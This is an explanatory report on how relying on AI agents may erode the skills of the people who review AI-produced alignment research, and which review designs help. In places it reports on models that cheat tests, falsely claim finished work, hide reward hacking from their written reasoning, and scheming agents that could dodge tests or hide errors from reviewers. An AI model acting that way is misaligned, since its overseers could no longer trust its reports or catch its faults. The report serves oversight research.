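The participants also explained what stopped them from thinking critically. Trust in the AI or reliance on it came up in 83 of the 319 responses, difficulty inspecting its answers in 58, and lack of time in 44. Eleven people thought checking was not their job, including one who wrote marketing material and left verification to another part of the team. Only 13 said they thought critically to improve their skills. If researchers are similar, a laboratory cannot expect many of them to keep in practice unless it gives them time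 and a reason.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using its coding agent, Claude Code, in February and August 2025. Anthropic (2025) published the results in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Staff estimated that they used Claude in 59 per cent of their daily work, up from 28 per cent a year earlier. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to it.

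Some employees feared they were losing skills. One explained that engineers who debug a difficult problem by hand learn how the system works by reading documentation and code unrelated to the fault, and that they miss this when Claude goes straight to the fault. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool and could discuss it from memory, but now had to ask the AI.

Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may weaken those skills by overusing it. One employee worried less about losing the ability to do a task alone than about losing the ability to use AI for it safely. A security engineer described Claude proposing a clever but dangerous solution, of the kind a talented junior engineer might suggest, and said it took experience to recognise the danger.

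Another engineer compared growing trust in Claude to using Google Maps. A driver at first uses it only for unfamiliar routes, but eventually accepts whatever route it suggests, even for the daily commute. The driver knows the commute well enough to question the route but no longer does. A researcher who reached that stage with an agent would have stopped checking work in her own field, where she is best able to find mistakes.

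Not everyone was concerned. One person said that AI still made them think problems through, and that testing ideas faster had helped them learn. Another admitted that their engineering skills were fading but expected to recover them if necessary. A third objected that people who worry about getting "rusty" assume programming will one day return to how it was before AI. That may be a good reason not to regret the loss of hand-written code, but the paradox of supervision remains, because someone who never writes code by hand again may still need to recognize a dangerous solution.

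The transcripts show that people were delegating more. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Design and planning grew from 1 to 10 per cent of Claude Code's tasks, although staff generally said they kept high-level design for themselves.

Anthropic did not test anyone's skills. The participants volunteered, their answers were not anonymous, and their employer sells the product they were discussing. Anthropic did not report how many participants feared losing skills. Participants' estimates of their own productivity should be treated with particular caution, since METR, an AI research nonprofit, found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped up their work on familiar code. The interviews also took place before Claude was writing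 almost all of the company's research code.

### The work researchers want to keep

Outside the AI companies, many young scientists would rather do the central parts of research themselves. Angelini and Lyrvall (2026), in *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, analysed a May and June 2025 survey of 3,785 PhD students in science, engineering and medicine. The students said how comfortable they were using AI for five research tasks, and a statistical model grouped those with similar answers.

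The largest group, 44 per cent of the students, was fairly comfortable with AI tracking and summarising the scientific literature, but not with AI writing articles, collecting and analysing data or designing experiments. Another 34 per cent were uncomfortable with all five uses, 16 per cent were broadly comfortable with all of them, and 7 per cent mostly answered "don't know". So nearly four in five were in groups reluctant to let AI design experiments or analyse data, which are among the first tasks that agents take over in automated alignment research.

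The students had chosen to take part, and the survey measured their comfort, not their skill or behaviour. Angelini and Lyrvall point out that people may use tools they disapprove of. A student who dislikes AI-designed experiments may still use them if everyone else in the laboratory does and publishes faster.

The students may also lose more than they expect by leaving the literature to AI. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) draws on work that treats synthesising the literature, designing studies, building arguments and writing as practices through which scientists become competent. Someone who reads only summaries gets little practice at skills that reviewers of safety research need, such as noticing when a paper's results don't fully support the claims in its abstract.

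Mathematicians have made a similar argument about solving problems. In September 2026, Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It appeared a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark. They argue that solving a problem is a tool for reaching conceptual understanding and a proxy for having reached it, according to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经). Mathematicians also set problems for students largely to develop the students' research abilities, and an answer from a machine does not serve that purpose.

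In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages written over decades, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects that interpreting what an AI system produces may take many people, as some human work already does.

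Nguyen's answer works better for mathematics than for alignment. Once a computer has checked a proof, mathematicians can take years to understand it, and the theorem will still be true. No program can check an overall safety assessment this way, so people must understand the argument to know whether it is sound, and they must do so before the developer deploys the next agent.

### Little attention from AI safety research

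AI researchers have published little about deskilling. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences for keywords linked to various risks. Of about 18,000 papers from 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety. Only 10 dealt with threats to people's thinking or mental health, and none dealt with deskilling. Seven leading AI developers also gave such threats little attention in the technical documents they published between 2022 and 2025.

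A keyword search can miss papers that use other terms, such as "skill formation" or "over-reliance". Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched only technical conferences for their main count, while much of the relevant work appears elsewhere. Lee and colleagues presented theirs at a conference on human-computer interaction, and the colonoscopy studies appeared in medical journals. The count therefore shows a gap in the technical literature, but is weaker evidence of how much is known overall.

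Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the neglect. Deskilling is harder to identify than, say, violent content, and companies have little commercial reason to encourage people to use their products less. The second reason applies more to customers than to a company's own safety reviewers, because a developer that plans to rely on its staff to catch dangerous mistakes has a strong interest in knowing whether they still can.

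### Directing research without doing it

Researchers who use AI may be exchanging one set of skills for another more than they are losing judgment. Lee and colleagues found that people who use AI spend less effort on carrying out tasks and more on telling the AI what is wanted, steering it and deciding whether the result is good enough, which the researchers call stewardship. Some of Anthropic's staff likened this to earlier changes in programming, such as when most programmers stopped managing a computer's memory by hand because newer languages did it for them. One engineer was glad to have learned the old techniques but preferred to think about what the code made possible.

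The comparison has a weakness. Most programmers can safely forget how memory works because the software that manages it very rarely fails, so they seldom need to check it. AI agents are not yet that reliable, so the alignment plans still need people to check them.

In Mirończuk's more careful version of the argument, a researcher who takes responsibility for a claim must be able to understand, justify and defend it, but need not be able to produce the result from scratch. She can check its sources, test it or compare it with alternatives. Mirończuk also cites Lin and Sohail (2026), who call the abilities involved "meta-skills": deciding whether and when to use a model, evaluating its output critically, and validating it before accepting, revising or rejecting it. This account of what good oversight requires is plausible, but Mirończuk's article is conceptual and doesn't show that someone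 who has never done the underlying work can acquire these abilities.

The examples of people directing AI successfully mostly involve people who learned by doing the work themselves. *Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialist in computational complexity who used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write up a theorem. Over eight prompts, the model planned the paper, drafted it and expanded the proofs. The specialist noticed that the draft left out relevant earlier work and corrected a false assumption in one of the supporting results. Emami and colleagues think that without such an expert the same process would probably have failed or produced a misleading paper. A senior engineer at Anthropic made a similar point about code, saying they knew what a good answer should look like because they had written software "the hard way". The engineer thought that a beginner would have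 to make a deliberate effort to keep learning.

These cases show that experience helps people direct AI, but not that doing the work is the only way to gain that experience, because nobody in them had learned to direct without it. Beginners may need feedback most, and agents could provide more of it. A beginner who would have run five experiments in a year by hand might direct a hundred and see whether each idea worked. She would miss what people learn from debugging, but she could learn a great deal about which ideas tend to succeed, perhaps faster than her supervisors did.

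That kind of learning depends on finding out who was right. The newcomer can find out within hours when agents test a training method against a good benchmark. But she may run a hundred experiments without discovering that she misjudged whether the benchmark measures anything important, or whether ten reassuring papers are more evidence than one. She would depend on senior colleagues to correct her on those questions, and Anthropic's staff reported that junior people were already bringing fewer of their questions to senior colleagues.

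## Why errors in AI-produced alignment research are hard to notice

Even senior researchers may be unable to tell when a body of research is misleading. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could therefore produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Their argument doesn't depend on reviewers losing any skill.

Bowkis and colleagues worry that a laboratory could wrongly believe it has a way of aligning the next system, because the research contains mistakes that nobody has noticed. They leave aside the possibility that a scheming agent sabotages the research, and the possibility that people and agents fail to find a method, in which case the laboratory would at least know it had none.

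Such mistakes are likely because alignment researchers cannot directly measure what they want to know. They can test a model's programming ability by giving it problems and counting the correct answers, but they cannot safely give a very capable agent the opportunity to cause serious harm to see whether it would. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, readings of the model's internal activity or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the real agent. They can get that judgment wrong in any one paper. Even if every paper is right, whoever combines them can reach the wrong conclusion by misjudging how much the papers depend on one another.

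Research by humans has the same weakness. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in agents' research would be harder to find.

### Five reasons to expect hidden errors

Developers train models partly on human ratings, which teaches the models to avoid the mistakes raters notice but not the ones they miss, since raters score a report with an unnoticed flaw as if the flaw weren't there. For example, suppose that 80 of 100 flawed reports lack a proper control experiment, which reviewers notice nine times in ten, and the other 20 use a test that was effectively in the model's training data, which reviewers notice one time in ten. The reviewers catch 74 of the 100. If further training removes nine-tenths of the missing controls and none of the leaked tests, 28 flawed reports remain, and the reviewers catch about 9 of them.

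In this example, undetected errors fall from 26 to about 19, so training for approval has improved the research. But the catch rate has dropped from 74 to 33 per cent even though the reviewers are as good as before, and a laboratory might wrongly conclude that they had become careless. Bowkis and colleagues also think that continued training could make the remaining errors harder and harder to spot. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that increasingly favoured hints about what would earn a reward over a direct instruction as it was trained to improve its capabilities. That is a single artificial test, but an agent with the same tendency would be inclined to write whatever its graders liked.

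Agents also make mistakes that people rarely make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might write a test for scheming and save it in a file called scheming_test.py. A model that can see the file name can detect the test and change its behaviour. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues, so the wording alone might reveal the test, and a human reviewer would not check for that. Once somebody has spotted the file name problem, a laboratory can easily use a program to search for similar ones. The difficulty therefore lies mainly with kinds of mistake that nobody has come across yet. Experience would help less with those, because today's reviewers learned where to look from errors that people made.

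Agents' errors may also coincide. A laboratory might have one agent design an honesty test, another run it and a third criticise the result. If all three are copies of one model, they have the same weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds), so the third may well overlook a flaw in the design that the first missed. Three people would have three chances to see it, though human reviewers have biases in common as well. Models from different companies might also share some blind spots, given how similar their hypotheses were in the test by Bisht and colleagues.

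The amount of research alone makes errors harder to notice. A reviewer with 40 hours a week can spend four hours on each of ten papers, but only 12 minutes on each of 200. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a larger body of evidence can also contain more connections that are hard to see. Ten papers form 45 pairs and 200 papers form 19,900, and any pair might share an assumption. The reviewer could ask an agent to pick the few most important papers, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's choice, which would also be hard for her to check.

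Lastly, the methods that would align a superintelligence may depend on arguments that people cannot follow. An agent might judge that a system is safe based on a pattern it learned across millions of transcripts, using concepts people have no words for. This is the most speculative of the five reasons. A reviewer who can't follow such an argument can refuse to rely on it. She is more likely to be misled if the agent also supplies a simplified version, and she approves the original argument because the simplified one makes sense.

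Bowkis and colleagues don't report any experiment comparing how often reviewers miss errors in agents' research and in people's. Agents' research is also easier to check in some ways. A reviewer can have an agent repeat an experiment ten times with small changes, which she could hardly ask of a colleague. These repetitions would expose many faults in code and measurements, but they would do little to correct a mistaken view of what the measurements mean, because each one would suggest the same interpretation.

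### Misleading output from current models

Researchers have already caught models producing misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs, reports that oversell unfinished work, and reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29 per cent of samples.

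Those figures come from two companies' separate tests, so they don't show which model is more honest, and the models tested were from before the summer of 2026. Impossible tasks are also an extreme case, since a model can pass only by cheating. The misbehaviour was easy to count because the testers knew in advance that any claim of success was false, but nobody has a set of correct answers to check a safety assessment against.

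*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found that models of the time sometimes used slightly illogical steps to make a speculative answer to a hard math problem look rigorously proved.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, misalignment is often easy to catch for now because models tend to state their intentions in the reasoning they write before answering. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes this reasoning as a great help to safety researchers, but not always a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

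Developers can also make the reasoning less informative by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of its reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

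If the hacks increased in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. The number not mentioned in the model's reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who monitored the model only by reading its reasoning would have seen a slight improvement, and someone who only counted suspicious words would have seen a large one.

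This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any production model. However, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Training for human approval could affect research reports in the same way, by removing the signs of a fault faster than the fault itself.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

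Sound papers can together lead to an unsound assessment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents write ten papers, each testing whether the next system is safe, and all ten report a pass. A safe system has a probability of 0.8 of passing any one test, and an unsafe system has a probability of 0.4. Before reading the papers, the reviewers think the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

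If the papers are independent, each pass doubles the odds that the system is safe, because 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. Ten passes multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so

P(unsafe | ten passes) = 1 / (1 + 1,024) ≈ 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, the tests cannot tell the two kinds of system apart, and an unsafe system passes each of them with a probability of 0.8, just as a safe one does. Ten passes are then less likely from an unsafe system than from a safe one by a factor of

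r = 0.9 × (0.4 / 0.8)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101,

which gives

P(unsafe | ten passes) = r / (1 + r) ≈ 9 per cent.

The ten results are the same as before, and each paper may have reported its result correctly, but the system is now over 90 times as likely to be unsafe. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the theory is wrong, in which case the ten passes provide no evidence about whether the system is safe.

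| Papers reporting a pass | Chance the system is unsafe, if the papers are independent | Chance the system is unsafe, if they share the doubtful theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

Agents could quickly write another 90 papers of the same kind, but these would reduce the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A single study that tested the theory itself and reduced the doubt about it from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would reduce the risk to about 1 per cent. So the reviewers' most important job in this example is to ask what the papers have in common and how likely it is to be wrong, which none of the ten papers measures.

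Researchers may not know that a shared assumption exists. They can easily see that two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal activity, but Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two papers are related as a pair. The dependence can also appear suddenly. For example, many papers might assume that a model cannot manipulate its own training, and if a new agent learns to do so, they will all fail at once.

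Asking more people doesn't necessarily help. Bowkis and colleagues mention that developers may reach an early assessment implicitly, by surveying their research staff. If the staff all learned the same theory, surveying 100 of them has the same defect as the 100 papers.

### When experience leads to good judgment

In most sciences, experiments eventually correct poor judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without evidence, that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to show that a field can make progress even when its experts judge badly, as long as it can test its ideas and survive being wrong. In alignment, researchers may find out that an assessment was too optimistic by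 deploying a misaligned agent.

The lack of feedback also limits how good any individual reviewer can become. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), the standard account of when to trust an expert's intuition, concludes that people develop skilled intuition only under two conditions. The situation must offer valid cues, meaning signs reliably connected with what the expert is judging, and the expert must be able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition misleads people, while Gary Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuition served them well. They expected to disagree but mostly didn't. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler) describes a clear consensus among researchers that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

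Nurses in neonatal intensive care seem to meet both conditions. Some could recognise a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Long-term political forecasters do not meet both conditions, because history is too complex to predict that far ahead. In a study by Philip Tetlock that ran for about 15 years, highly educated experts made no better long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

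An alignment researcher gets quick feedback on her code but not on an overall safety assessment. Nobody knows whether any signs would reliably indicate scheming in AI systems more capable than today's.

The feedback a safety reviewer gets may mislead her. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for a setting in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A safety reviewer might clear an agent and see it behave well for a year, which would seem to confirm her judgment. But an agent that was scheming and waiting for a better opportunity would behave well too. The good record would rule out cruder kinds of misalignment, but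 not scheming, which is what the assessment is mainly meant to detect.

Her confidence would be a poor guide as well. Kahneman and Klein write that people's confidence often depends more on how consistent their information is than on how good it is, so flimsy, redundant evidence makes them overconfident. Ten papers that agree because they share an assumption are this kind of evidence. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain that he could tell how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt as if he understood each candidate.

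Experts can also be skilled at one part of a job and not at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging hard data, such as the money a company is owed, but much worse at judging signs of fraud. Neither the experts nor the people watching them can easily tell where the skill ends. A researcher who is nearly always right about whether an experiment ran properly might feel just as sure about what it implies for the next agent, and her colleagues might trust her equally on both.

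This limits how much practice can help. The airline pilots who had flown by hand more recently tended to do it more accurately, but a pilot can see at once from the instruments that the aircraft has drifted off course. A researcher who wrote a safety assessment without AI every month would stay used to writing them, but if nobody could tell her which ones were wrong, she might make the same mistake every time and grow more confident in it.

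It also weakens the worry about erosion in one respect. If people were never good at the hardest safety judgments, reliance on AI cannot take that skill away. But they could still lose skills they learned from feedback, and some of those matter for safety reviews. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise that a case is anomalous as a sign of genuine expertise. They also observe that people whose work involves clear feedback and direct consequences, such as weather forecasters and engineers, tend to know the limits of their knowledge. Researchers get that kind of feedback from writing code and running experiments, which is where they have most often discovered that they were wrong. If agents take over this work, researchers will be left with the judgments on which they get the least correction.

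Statistical formulas often judge as well as people or better, but a laboratory assessing a new kind of agent lacks the data to build one. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which statistical methods beat human judges in 63, did about equally well in 65 and lost in 8. Building such a formula requires a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar past cases and some assurance that conditions won't change. Lenders have all of these for personal loans, but the laboratory has no past cases in which it knows which agents were scheming.

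### Harder errors and weaker reviewers

Bowkis and colleagues claim that even good reviewers would miss errors in agents' research. The claim that relying on AI makes reviewers worse is independent of this, and the evidence for it from pilots, doctors and programmers is mixed. To distinguish the two effects, a laboratory would have to test over time how well reviewers catch errors of constant difficulty. If they caught those as often as before but missed more errors in the latest research, the errors would have become harder to notice, rather than the reviewers becoming worse.

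The two effects would combine over successive generations of agents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents draft a safety assessment for each of five generations, and each draft has a 10 per cent chance of containing a mistake that would clear an unsafe agent. Reviewers catch 80 per cent of such mistakes in the first generation. Each effect, where it operates, lowers this catch rate by a tenth of its current value with each new generation.

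| | Catch rate in the first generation | Catch rate in the fifth generation | Chance that reviewers miss at least one such mistake in five generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Errors become harder to find | 80% | 52% | 16% |
| Reviewers become worse | 80% | 52% | 16% |
| Both | 80% | 34% | 21% |

With both effects, the overall risk is about twice what it would be if nothing changed. The table's figures are for drafts that never improve. If the chance of a mistake in the draft halved with each generation, the overall risk would be about 6 per cent even with both effects, lower than in the first row. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that agents will improve this way by default at hard-to-supervise tasks, because training them on flawed human judgments will pass on the flaws. Better feedback in training, perhaps from structured methods such as debate between AI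 systems, might change that.

The two effects could also make each other worse, although the table treats them as unrelated. A reviewer who finds fewer errors gets less practice and may come to trust the agents more. If developers then use her ratings to train the next agent, the training will no longer discourage the errors she has stopped noticing.

Mistakes can also carry over from one generation to the next. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if agents invented a flawed measure of alignment, the flaw would affect all later research that relied on it. The consequences would be worse if reviewers wrongly cleared a scheming agent, because that agent would help write the next assessment and the reviewers would then be looking for errors it had hidden on purpose.

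## Ways of consulting AI that keep the researcher thinking

A laboratory can decide when reviewers see an agent's answer, how much of it they see and what they must do before accepting it, even if it cannot make the agent's errors easier to see. Warning people about errors is a weak defence, since even doctors trained to evaluate AI output did worse when the AI's advice contained errors. Changing how people consult the AI has shown more promise, although most of the experiments tested members of the public on short tasks.

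### Deciding before seeing the answer

People tend to follow an AI based on their general impression of how good it is, and rarely weigh each recommendation on its merits. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts this habit when a person is making a decision. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor might have to pause or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times in four. In two ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In three forcing designs, people had to choose for themselves before seeing the suggestion, wait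 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64 per cent of the time with the ordinary designs and 48 per cent with the forcing designs. Forcing raised the share who identified the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent. People working without AI managed 49 per cent on the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. Forcing also didn't improve performance across all the meals, which included both right and wrong suggestions.

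Participants found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do with it when the AI was wrong, so researchers who chose their own review software might well choose the less protective kind. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited most from the forcing designs. When the AI's advice was wrong, they chose both ingredients correctly 11 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent, while the rise for everyone else, from 3 to about 6 per cent, could have been due to chance. Alignment research presumably attracts people who like thinking hard, so this result is mildly encouraging for the field.

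Later work with language models shows that people can still over-rely on AI after committing to an answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer difficult logic questions from the American law-school admission test, then read advice from GPT-4o and answer again. The researchers made half of the advice wrong. When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants who saw it in its ordinary form switched to it 56 per cent of the time if it was wrong and 66 per cent of the time if it was correct. Across all the groups, accuracy rose from 36 to 46 per cent, but it would have reached 62 per cent if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. Because everyone answered first, the experiment cannot show how much worse they would have done without that step.

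Experts also move towards the AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts' final estimates fell, on average, about halfway between their own independent estimates and the AI's, whether or not the change made them more accurate. They moved closer to the AI's estimates under time pressure. Averaging two estimates is often sensible when their errors are unrelated. But a reviewer who puts the risk of scheming at 20 per cent, reads an agent's estimate of 2 per cent and settles on 11 has not found out why the two disagree.

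A stricter procedure might make her look for the reason. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes software that hides the AI's answer until the accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level. Nobody yet knows whether this reduces harmful reliance or makes people cling to their own mistakes. It would at least leave a record of what the reviewer thought before she saw the AI's answer.

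Forming an independent judgment also takes time, possibly most of the time the AI was meant to save, and it helps only if the reviewer knows enough to reach a better answer. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do, and that measures aimed only at the biases have had inconsistent results. A forcing function may therefore do little for a reviewer who has lost the relevant skill or never had it.

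### Explanations and stated confidence

Asking the AI to explain its answer can help a reviewer find flaws in its reasoning, but only if the reviewer checks the explanation, which is hard work. People may instead take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. A language model can also write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. In that case, the explanation makes people more willing to accept the AI's answers without making them better at telling which are right.

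*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of an AI's output cause this problem. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of its work. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right only about 60 per cent of the time.

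When the assistant judged a sentence correctly, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for people without help. When it misjudged a sentence, people who saw all three were significantly less accurate than those without help. People who saw only the search results and quotations did better than the unaided group when the assistant was right (79.3 per cent) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0 against 61.5 per cent). Some of the evidence the assistant collected may have been useful even when its verdict was wrong.

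Jain and colleagues also tried showing people two opposing arguments, one for each verdict. This neither helped nor harmed them significantly, perhaps because they ignored both. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested explanations that argue both for and against a claim. According to Jain and colleagues, research on such explanations shows that people over-rely on AI less but reject good advice more often.

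The advantage of showing evidence alone disappeared with practice. When Jain and colleagues later tested the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. Evidence alone no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the full output with a confidence score made people less accurate overall. A laboratory would therefore have to retest its review tools as its staff became more or less skilled.

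An AI assistant's stated confidence can help a laboratory decide which cases people should judge. Jain and colleagues found that their assistant was right more often when it was more confident. They accepted its verdict when it was confident and otherwise used the majority view of several people, which gave 89.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.7 per cent for the assistant alone. Letting those people see the evidence raised the figure to 91.3 per cent.

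This approach depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it with GPT-5-mini on a wider range of questions, including some about detecting deception. Accuracy rose only from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent. The model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong, and there was little to gain because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy on the questions where it was least confident rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. About two-thirds of this benefit came from people adopting the model's suggestion when it was right. On questions the model got wrong, their accuracy rose by only about 5 points, which could be chance.

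Marking the doubtful parts of an answer had a mixed effect in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, who highlighted words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability. On the logic questions, people switched to wrong advice less often (38 per cent of the time instead of 56). They also seemed to switch to correct advice less often (52 per cent instead of 66), though that difference could be due to chance. The highlights may have pointed people to the wrong places, because a word can have a low probability simply when there are several likely ways to phrase the same conclusion.

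A plain reminder to verify the advice did better. With it, people switched to wrong advice 44 per cent of the time and to correct advice 71 per cent. It made no clear improvement when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues also expect people to eventually stop noticing a fixed warning. Another version, which argued for an answer without stating it, also reduced over-reliance on the logic questions, but people spent much longer on the advice.

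### Prompts that make people reflect

The guided tutor in the school mathematics experiment protected learners by withholding solutions. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, left full solutions available and tried to influence how often people asked for them. Their 704 participants practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. After each practice problem, some participants received metacognitive feedback, which helps people monitor and direct their own thinking. It was a short comment on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to notice about their understanding next time.

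The feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would request a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95 per cent interval 0.22 to 1.00). It also raised the odds of answering a test question correctly (odds ratio 1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33). People who received it scored about 66 per cent on the test, compared with about 60 per cent for AI users who did not. Both results passed the one-sided tests that Maier and colleagues had planned in advance, but the intervals are wide enough that the true effects could be close to zero.

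A points system had no significant effect on either outcome. It gave people 10 points for a correct answer reached alone or with general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. People used the assistant less for everything, apparently including general guidance, which didn't reduce their score. The feedback more selectively reduced requests for full answers. People who had just requested one did so again on the next problem 56 per cent of the time with feedback, compared with 70 per cent without it.

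Even so, people who received feedback were no better at predicting their test scores, and they did about as well as people who had practised without AI. The assistant's answers were correct, so the experiment didn't test whether people would catch errors. The findings suggest that a weekly note showing a newcomer to a research group how often she let an agent do all the debugging might be an easy way to change her habits, but it might not help her recognise what she still doesn't understand.

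Other prompts direct attention to the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people an AI's plans for five writing tasks and drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final assessment, one group had to identify what the AI had assumed at one step, and a second had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

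People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty plans significantly less often than those who answered the "what if" question, but not significantly less often than the control group. Users nevertheless considered the "what if" question more helpful. A further analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between participants, appears to link the assumptions prompt to less accurate feedback than no prompt. But it also shows people doing better on the faulty plans than on the sound ones, the opposite of the raw results, so its outcome may have been coded backwards. If so, the analysis favours the prompt. The experiment is a reason to try asking about assumptions, but not yet good evidence that it works.

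An assistant could also ask questions instead of giving answers. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment on creative work in which such an assistant preserved people's sense of ownership and the quality of their ideas, but required more effort.

An AI assistant could also direct people to the decisions that most need them. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide each question into parts, answer them, and flag those on which its confidence was below 80 per cent for a person to answer. On the questions the model had been least sure of, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for questions about long texts and by 10 for factual searches, but did not rise for detecting deception. They suspect that the model divided the deception questions into parts about what a conversation was about, and none about whether the AI in it was being deceptive. A safety reviewer could have the same problem if an agent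 chose which parts of an experiment she should check, because the agent might never show her the question that mattered.

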